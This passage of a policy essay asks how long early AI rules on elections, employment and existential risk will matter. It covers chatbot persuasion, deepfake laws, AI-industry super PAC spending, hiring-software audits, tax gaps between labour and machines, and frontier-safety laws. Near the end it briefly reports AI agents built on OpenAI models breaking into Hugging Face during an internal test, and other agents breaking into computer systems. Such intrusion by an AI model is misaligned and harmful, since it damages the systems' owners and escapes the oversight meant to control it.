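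The effect could be larger for chatbots that people already use. If half of voters asked the same assistant about the election, and it persuaded 3% of them to switch to the same candidate, the margin would move by three points. This assumes that the assistant is as persuasive as a model instructed to persuade, and there is no evidence that such a shift has happened in a real election. It would still be the most serious case, because opponents could not easily offset it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies which build such systems could sway elections by deciding which positions their models will argue for. California's two laws concerned deceptive portrayals, so they would not have applied to a chatbot that made an honest but one-sided case. The AI Act's list would not obviously cover it either, unless somebody intended the system to influence votes.

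Deepfakes have attracted more legislation than chatbots, but the evidence for their effects is weaker. Christopher Lucas, a political scientist, testified for the challengers in the California case that studies find deepfakes have small or statistically insignificant effects on beliefs and attitudes compared with the same falsehoods in text. He was the challengers' paid expert, but he had also run an experiment with Soubhik Barari and Kevin Munger in which a fake video of a political scandal deceived people about as often as fake audio or text did. California's own expert conceded that research on the effects is limited.

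Surveys of real elections support the same conclusion. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have produced most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. The most-cited possible exception is Slovakia's election of September 2023. Two days before the vote, people began sharing fabricated audio in which the leader of Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party lost by about five points, and nobody knows how much the audio affected the margin.

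A convincing deepfake released on the last evening of a very close race might still decide an election, and it would be hard to tell afterwards whether it had. But that possibility gives little support to the idea that the wording of a deepfake law passed in 2024 will determine who governs 20 years later.

### The AI industry's money in 2026

AI companies and their investors could affect elections more directly by paying for campaigns. Super PACs are groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of candidates. They exist because courts extended the reasoning of *Buckley* in 2010.

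Two networks fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, funded mainly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants one national framework instead of state laws. Public First supports candidates who favour stricter regulation. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News reviewed federal records for *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The table gives the results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

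| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but these rates are almost no evidence of which group spent its money better. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and more than 90% of House members who seek re-election normally win. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED finding relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. It and a linked group reportedly spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

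Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many have never heard of the candidates. Its most famous success was the defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. But Public First spent nearly twice as much on his behalf, so money from the AI industry cannot fully explain his loss. The advertisements didn't always mention AI, either. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one for a Texas Republican that referred only to "promoting American technology investment", so people who voted for him were hardly voting on AI rules.

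Winning candidates also did not always do what their backers wanted. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules. The campaign against Bores also mobilised its opponents, and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

The election results could still understate the influence of the money, because a legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thinks members of Congress will be more afraid of their voters, two-thirds of whom said in the NBC exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good. We could test whether the spending deters legislators by comparing how many AI bills they introduce in states where the networks spent heavily and in similar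 states where the networks did not.

Stopping a bill is also easier than passing one, because 41 senators can sustain a filibuster. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election. His group's own national framework would face the same obstacle, so money spent on blocking bills mainly preserves the existing rules, or the lack of them.

### Precedent, platforms and incumbents

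Early rules on AI in elections could last because courts turn them into precedent, because platforms build them into their practices, or because they help the people in office who could repeal them.

Precedent looks the most durable. A final ruling on deepfakes could last as long as *Buckley* has, though the Supreme Court sometimes overrules itself.

Platforms' practices can spread further than any ruling but are much easier to change. Kohls's video is still on YouTube with a label calling it "altered or synthetic content", although neither California law is in force against the platform. A company that has built a labelling system for one country can use it everywhere at little extra cost. It can also drop the system whenever its owner changes his mind, as Meta did with its fact-checking programme in the United States, whose end it announced in January 2025. Google and Meta could also resume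 political advertising in the EU whenever they thought it worthwhile. For now, their withdrawal affects European campaigns more than many of the regulation's provisions do, and small parties that relied on cheap online advertising may be affected most.

Election rules are special because they can give incumbents an advantage, but for AI this is the mechanism with the least evidence behind it. AB 2655 would have let candidates and elected officials sue platforms over deceptive content, and Alliance Defending Freedom objects that this gave the power to sue to the people most likely to use it against critics. That worry is reasonable, but challengers could have sued too. Incumbents also cannot always keep the election rules that suit them. New Zealand's two main parties had alternated in government for decades under a system that gave small parties very few seats, until voters replaced it in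 a 1993 referendum.

A weaker version of this mechanism seems to operate through the people who write AI laws. Scott Wiener, the author of California's main AI safety law, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI Act, both won seats in the House with Public First's help. They can now defend state laws against preemption in Congress. Rutinel's win came too late for his own law, which Colorado had already replaced in May.

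## What is at stake in rules on AI in employment?

The Colorado law that Rutinel helped write covered companies that use AI to make decisions about people, such as whom to interview or promote. It offered nothing to workers whose jobs AI takes over entirely. California's new laws have a similar limit. According to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, they mostly concern employers who use AI to fire or monitor workers, not those who replace workers with it.

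Older rules about taxes, company ownership, social insurance and the right to strike help determine who gains when AI replaces people, though few of them mention AI. Over several decades, they probably matter more than rules written for AI, because they affect which technologies firms buy and perhaps how much political power workers keep. But the evidence about them is more indirect.

### New York's missing audits

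Software already helps manage many workers. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, 90% of American managers said they had at least one such tool in place, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan.

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates ten business days before using the tool.

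The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other evidence. Employers judge in private whether their tools meet this test. The city's enforcement was also lax. In December 2025 the New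 York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

Local Law 144 could easily last for decades in this condition, because hardly any employer feels burdened enough to seek its repeal, and applicants who never see a notice don't know they are missing one.

### Who has to prove it?

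California's "No Robo Bosses Act" makes it harder for employers to exempt themselves. According to National Law Review, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on human review and notice. The employer may not use the system's output if the human reviewer cannot corroborate it with personnel files, interviews or other evidence.

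Employers may still be tempted to skip the review, because the penalty is $500 per violation and employees can't sue under the Act itself. If a proper review takes half an hour and costs $30, an employer who cares only about the penalty will skip it whenever the chance of being caught is below 6%. Employers actually have a stronger incentive to comply, because public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and employees may try to enforce the Act through another California statute.

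The bill got weaker as it moved through the legislature. Earlier versions, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of their data from the last 12 months. The final Act gives employees only a description of the data.

Two less prominent provisions could matter more in the long run because they concern workers' ability to organise. The first bars employers from using an automated system to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against those workers. The second lets a union waive the Act's protections in a collective agreement, provided the agreement does so explicitly, sets pay and conditions, and protects workers against algorithmic discrimination. This gives unions more to bargain with, since they could give up human review in exchange for higher pay.

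California also passed a modest law on replacing workers with AI. From January 2027, SB 951 requires employers that must already announce mass layoffs to disclose when AI or other automation is wholly or substantially the cause. They must list the occupations affected, the functions they are automating and the type of technology, and a state agency will publish summaries, according to the National Law Review. The law doesn't prevent layoffs, but by 2035 it could give legislators a record of jobs lost to automation. That record will have gaps if employers blame a weak economy instead.

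### Colorado starts again

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's original AI Act in May 2024 but publicly asked legislators to reconsider it. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) reports that, after repeated deadlocks, they postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect.

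The replacement drops the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with annual impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. From January 2027, employers must instead tell applicants and employees before a tool materially influences an important decision about them, and explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days. On request, they must also let people correct their data and, where commercially reasonable, have the decision reconsidered by a trained person with authority to overrule the software.

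Colorado's draft rules of October 2026 put the burden of proof on employers too. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, the rules presume that a candidate's score influenced the decision if the manager saw the score and the decision matches it, even if the manager interviewed everyone. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption and at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties.

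Colorado adopted final rules in late November, but it cannot enforce the law yet. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that a court order bars enforcement until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's expected motion to block the law. xAI had 28 days after the rules were adopted to file the motion, and it may decide not to.

Some companies had already prepared for the original Act. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) says that companies with compliance programmes based on impact assessments built them for a statute that will never take effect. Their investment evidently didn't create enough support to save the old duties. Perhaps companies defend a rule only once their competitors have to follow it too.

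The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, monitors performance, or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. The duties for such software don't start until December 2027. The Act's ban on using AI to infer employees' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. Member states may keep or adopt laws that protect workers better than the Act does.

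### How taxes affect what people invent

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, each of which a firm gives to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. Inventors can work on automating more tasks or on creating new ones that people do better than machines. They pursue whichever promises more profit, so a rule that makes workers more expensive relative to machines also shifts research towards replacing workers. Economists call this directed technical change.

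The American tax system favours equipment and software over labour. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at between 25.5% and 33.5%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. They calculated that setting both taxes at their optimal levels would raise employment by about 4%.

Suppose a worker and an AI service can each process 1,000 insurance claims a month equally well. The worker would do the work for $4,000 after tax, while the AI service costs $4,400 to provide.

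| | Worker | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $4,000 | $4,400 |
| Tax | $1,000 (25%) | $220 (5%) |
| Cost to the firm | $5,000 | $4,620 |

The firm saves $380 a month by automating, but the government loses $780 in tax. Even if the worker values the free time at a full $4,000, people as a whole are $400 worse off. With a 15% tax on both, the worker would cost $4,600 and the AI service $5,060, so the firm would keep the worker.

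The effects of the tax gap can also outlast it. If sales encourage vendors to improve the AI service and its cost falls by 10%, to $3,960, the service becomes cheaper than the worker even without taxes, and closing the gap won't bring the job back. This isn't necessarily a loss, since the claims now cost less to process. But if the same research could have produced a tool that let the worker process them for $3,000, the early tax gap has led everyone to the worse technology, as in Arthur's model.

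Tax breaks for machines have also proved durable. In 2002 Congress let companies deduct part of the cost of new equipment immediately, as a temporary stimulus. It let the provision lapse, revived it, raised the deduction to 100% in 2017 and made that permanent in 2025, during a boom in spending on AI servers. Defenders of the deduction correctly point out that it treats equipment the same as wages under corporate tax, since companies already deduct wages immediately. But most of the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on equipment comes from income and payroll taxes on wages, which have no equivalent for machines.

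A special tax on automation is harder to design than equal taxes, because legislators have to decide whether a spreadsheet or a dishwasher counts as automation. In Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, the economics writer Noah Smith objects more broadly to "steering" technology. He argues that nobody knows when they invent something whether it will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists, but their hiring and pay then rose sharply.

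This is a strong objection to a panel of experts that decides which AI research to encourage. It is much weaker against narrowing the gap between taxes on labour and capital, because legislators can stop favouring machines without forecasting anything. They do need to consider how far higher taxes on capital would reduce investment, since less investment would eventually hurt wages too. Economists disagree about the size of that reduction.

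### Bargaining, benefits and ownership

Bargaining rights can influence which technology is built and bought without anyone in government choosing it. A 1972 German law requires employers to get the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing devices that monitor staff. The law now applies to much AI software, and in 2021 parliament gave the councils a right to expert help in assessing AI. A vendor that wants German customers therefore has a reason to design tools that employees will accept. But where unions are weak, an employer may choose a machine because it weakens them further, as McCormick did.

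Social insurance affects how much people lose when a machine replaces them. Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, which suits someone between two similar jobs much better than someone whose occupation is disappearing. Americans who lose their jobs may also lose their health insurance, which is often tied to employment as a legacy of wartime policy.

People could instead share in the gains as owners. Alaska began saving part of its oil revenue in a public fund in 1976, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend whether or not they work. Politicians have cut the dividend several times but have never abolished it.

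A public fund that buys shares in AI companies would cost much less to set up before the companies' values rise. A 5% stake in a company worth $100 billion costs $5 billion, but it would cost $50 billion if the company's value rose tenfold. The public would also share the losses if the company failed.

### Would workers still be able to change the rules?

One argument for settling these questions early is that workers may be unable to correct bad rules later. They have won better rules partly because they could strike, and because governments needed their taxes and military service. If AI can do the work, they lose much of this leverage.

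*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops this into a theory of how people could lose control of society without any AI rebelling. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without human participation. Firms replace workers because their competitors do. A government funded by AI companies' profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content. AI also produces more of the news and culture through which people would notice the change and object.

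These trends can reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn more from automation can spend more on lobbying for laws that permit further automation. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent even if no single step looks dramatic.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that advanced economies built welfare states to stave off the threat of socialist revolution, and that these welfare states survive because capital and labour depend on each other. On this account, if AGI ends that dependence, elites will have a reason to undo reforms like public education and no reason to support a basic income.

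Carvalho also describes how AI companies could gain power through the government's budget. If AI displaced workers, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed benefits. The government would then have to "strike a deal" with AI companies to tax them instead, and in return they would gain influence over how it spends money. Governments outside the United States would be in a worse position, because the companies could move their recorded profits to tax havens. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk and accepts that cheap, widely available AI would reduce the companies' market power, but he thinks democratic institutions could be damaged anyway.

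If they are right, workers should try to win a basic income or a public stake in AI while employers still need them. But a group strong enough to refuse a basic income in 2045 might also be strong enough to repeal one passed in 2030. The long-lived policies that Freitas-Groff studied give some reason to think a basic income would last, but those policies survived in states that still depended on their workers.

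Workers' leverage need not fall in proportion to the number of jobs. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers, fewer than one in 3,000 of the country's workers, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of 62% over six years. They succeeded because nobody else could do their work. Partial automation can even increase the leverage of the workers who remain, if everything else stops without them. The argument therefore depends on AI being able to do almost every essential job, a much stronger assumption than large job losses.

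Another reply is that people don't need to earn wages to vote. Most Americans over 65 have stopped working, yet they vote at higher rates than young people, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Welfare states also support children and people too disabled to work. But workers' taxes pay for much of this support, and many workers expect to need it themselves one day. Pensioners have kept political power in a society where most adults work, so we can't infer from their case what would happen if hardly anyone did.

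Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing wages. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time in a 2011 study and found that growing oil wealth did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it struck oil in 1969, and it still is. If Norway is a good guide, it matters a great deal what institutions a country has before its government stops needing workers' taxes, which supports acting early. The comparison is limited, though, because Norway still needs people to work as nurses, teachers and soldiers, and AI might eventually do those jobs.

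Kulveit and colleagues may also underestimate how strongly people would resist, a criticism Jedlička makes of theories of this kind. But people may not see the danger to themselves. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center report in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected a major impact on their own job.

### What has happened to jobs so far?

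AI hasn't caused mass unemployment, though it may have made it harder for young people to start a career. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. Their August 2026 update reported no widespread displacement but a 19% employment gap between 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI and their peers. An earlier version put the gap at 16%, and *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) treats that figure as evidence that the transformation has already begun.

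In September 2026, Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. Smith likewise points out that employment rates are about the same as before ChatGPT for young graduates and for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54.

The two sets of findings may be compatible. Suppose the most exposed jobs employ 15% of young graduates, and the number of those jobs falls by 19%. Then about 2.9% of young graduates have to look for other work. If two-thirds of them find it, unemployment among young graduates rises by about one percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of an ordinary slowdown.

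It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so the spread of remote work may have led managers to hire experienced people instead, or to send junior work abroad. A tax change that took effect in 2022 also made software developers more expensive to employ. However, the 2025 version of the payroll study found a similar pattern after excluding computer jobs and jobs suited to remote work, so these explanations probably don't account for the whole gap.

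Studies of individual companies don't settle how AI affects employment. Smith cites one in which companies that adopted AI hired more workers than others in the same industry, but growing companies may be more likely to buy AI. Economists' forecasts also differ. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, reported in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth.

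Even a temporary shortage of first jobs could have lasting effects. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first, and the loss took about ten years to fade. A policy adopted five years late may therefore fail to help the people who most needed it.

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, Brynjolfsson and three other researchers released a statement calling for action before the evidence is clear. More than 200 people signed it at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories two days later. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build institutions that "steer AI in a direction that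 complements humans and benefits society".

In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Fortune (2026) read the statement as an admission that economists are "flying blind". John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought this lack of knowledge was a good reason not to act. He mocked the idea that policymakers should steer AI "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine.

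The statement names no policies, which is probably why people as different as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson could sign it. Smith refused because he didn't want to endorse whatever proposals might follow. Görgen complains that it gives no one a specific obligation, although executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. He also thinks it ignores poorer countries, which could lose the service jobs they export while the profits from automation go to American and Chinese companies.

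McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, also declined to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), he objects to building new institutions for harms that may turn out to be small or that existing institutions may be able to handle. He edited the letter to ask people to study AI's effects now and develop the ability to respond quickly.

That is sensible advice if governments will still have the power and the motive to respond once the harms are visible, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt they will. This year's employment figures are little help in judging who is right, because workers could keep their jobs for years while their bargaining power declined, or lose many jobs and still win elections. The sources of government revenue may be more informative. Individual income and payroll taxes, most of which people pay on their earnings from work, still provide over 80% of US federal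 revenue. A government that depends on workers for so much of its revenue can't easily ignore them, and a steady fall in the share of revenue that comes from wages would be an early sign that it could.

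## What is at stake in rules on existential risk from AI?

McAfee advises studying AI's effects on jobs and responding quickly once they appear. This approach cannot work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to respond. A rule that prevents extinction for only a few years can make a permanent difference, even if the legislature then repeals it.

### A ten-year rule with a permanent effect

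Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year. This figure is illustrative, and nobody knows the true one. Without any rule, the chance of surviving a decade is 0.99 to the power of ten, or 90.4%. A rule that halves the annual risk raises that chance to 95.1%.

If the legislature repeals the rule at the end of the decade, the annual risk returns to 1%, but the rule's effect on survival during that decade remains. There is about a 1 in 21 chance that people are still alive at that point only because of the rule, in which case everything they and their descendants do is one of its consequences. On Freitas-Groff's measure, the same rule would score at most ten extra years in force.

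This effect is also easier to judge as good or bad than the effect of California's advertising label, because almost everyone agrees that it would be worse to have no people in 2126.

### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the more dangerous we think the world is, the less we gain by making it safer for a while. He is responding to the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because humanity could survive for billions of years. People who hold this view often also think the risk is very high. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk stays that high, we shouldn't expect humanity to last that long.

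In the example, a constant risk of 1% a year gives humanity an expected future of only about 100 years. The rule raises the chance of surviving the first decade by 4.7 percentage points, which adds about 4.7 expected years (4.7% of 100). Including the extra time expected within the decade, the total gain is 4.9 years.

Thorstad uses centuries instead of years, but the algebra is the same. If each period of human existence has value *v* and the risk in each period is *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Cutting the risk in the present period by a fraction *f* adds exactly *fv*, whatever *r* is. So halving the risk for one year is worth half a year of human existence, and halving it for ten years is worth about five. If the annual risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the rule would be about a tenth as likely to prevent extinction, but the expected future it saved would be about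 ten times as long.

More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing existential risk less than one might expect. *High risk, low reward* considers an action that cuts a 20% risk this century by a tenth, which is worth a tenth of a century in the simple model. If each century is better than the last by a steady amount, the action is worth half a century. In the simple model, cutting the risk by a tenth in this and every future century, which no law could plausibly do, would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

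The best reply is that the risk may fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have powerful technology but haven't learned to control it. If we are living through such a time, surviving it would give us a long and safe future. The table shows how many expected years the ten-year rule adds if the 1% risk lasts until a given date and then falls permanently.

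| When the 1% risk ends | Falls to 0.1% a year | Falls to 0.001% a year |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 47 | 4,700 |
| After 100 years | 22 | 1,900 |
| After 500 years | 5 | 39 |
| Never | 5 | 5 |

The rule has enormous value only if the danger ends soon and very little risk remains afterwards. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. They should try hard to survive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

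Thorstad sees little reason to expect both conditions to hold. The present is dangerous because of technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will become more prudent and patient, but Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. However, Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas most people who worry about AI think the source is the technology itself. Countries also tend to spend too little on safety, because most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

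Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single body that can manage every other risk. This possibility may be the most important one for rules on AI. It depends on the body lasting and using its power well. If the body used its power badly, the resulting world might count as an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad's opponents don't have to be confident that the risk will fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Suppose, in the example, that the risk has a 10% chance of falling to 0.001% after the first decade and a 90% chance of staying at 1% forever. The rule is then worth about 470 years on average, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that the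 risk falls. Thorstad could answer that 10% is far too high, but the average drops below ten years only if that chance is below about one in 1,000.

Legislators can ignore most of this dispute if the annual risk is anywhere near 1%. Halving a 1% annual risk for a decade would reduce the chance that everyone dies by 4.7 percentage points. With more than 8 billion people alive, that would save over 370 million lives in expectation. If the annual risk were a thousand times smaller, halving it for a decade would still save about 400,000. Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk may be valuable, but not astronomically so.

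The size of the risk and whether a rule would reduce it matter more to a legislator. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI fail, working on problems like poverty, global health and climate change becomes relatively more attractive. Nobody has measured how much any law on frontier AI reduces the risk.

### The laws so far

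California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and the EU's AI Act includes duties for the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises most of these rules for people who work at AI companies. The table compares the main rules with the White House accord of September 2026.

| | Who has to follow it | Main duties | Penalties | Who could undo it |
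|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | The state legislature and governor |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | A more detailed framework; reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The state legislature and governor |
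| The EU's AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, unless the AI Office exempts them | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model | The European Parliament and most national governments, if the Commission proposes it |
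| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | Any company, for itself |

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they test for dangerous capabilities, decide whether to release a model, and keep outsiders from stealing it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, which matters because a model could cause harm before anyone outside the company can use it.

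The law requires developers to follow the frameworks they write. If a company writes in its framework that it will hire outside testers and then doesn't, it can be fined. But the company decides what to include. The law sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop, and a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fines are also small, since a company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in the maximum penalty for one violation in about 18 hours.

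California defines a catastrophe far more broadly than extinction. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* puts the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The broad definition seems sensible because regulators can learn from a catastrophe that kills 50 people.

Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weaker than earlier proposals. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*,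 and New York's final law is quite similar to it.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires safety audits from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out this requirement among the state laws. An outside auditor can notice that a company has overlooked a danger or has not done what it says it did, while a disclosure law mostly depends on the company to report such failures. However, Illinois can repeal or postpone the audits with an ordinary law, and this will be easiest before they start, as with the EU's high-risk duties.

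The EU's duties for the most capable models are harder to undo. They have applied since August 2025, the Omnibus did not change them, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to bring in independent evaluators for a new model, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model before release. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it, so it must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

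### What would it take for these laws to last?

A law against existential risk needs to last only as long as the danger does, but it has to cover the dangerous models for all of that time. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a developer in 2030 could match a model at the 2026 threshold in California's SB 53 with about an eightieth of the computing. The law would still be in force, but it might not cover that developer.

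The Commission can designate a model that falls below the AI Act's threshold, whereas California relies on its legislature to update the law. ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law* reports that the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but legislators can ignore them. If Freitas-Groff is right that attention fades, legislators are more likely to ignore the recommendations in 2035 than in 2027.

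Congress could also preempt the state laws. Keith reports that it had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would require outside review of the largest developers. Under the text in U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed organisations would assess both whether a developer's safety framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. A developer can comply with SB 53 even if its framework is inadequate.

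Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came after AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

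If Congress had passed the bill in July, the law might not have covered incidents like the one that prompted it. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu wanted the bill passed before the end of the year, but it was still in committee in late November. If this Congress doesn't pass it, the next one will have to start again.

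### The White House accord

The Trump administration preferred promises from companies. In June 2026 the president signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers can refuse (Newsday, 2026). On 29 September, after further disclosures of AI agents breaking into computer systems, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president praised this approach as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

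The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page accord. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from breaking into other systems. Each also promises to have both an internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator check that this works, and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of these measures.

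Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits under very different standards.

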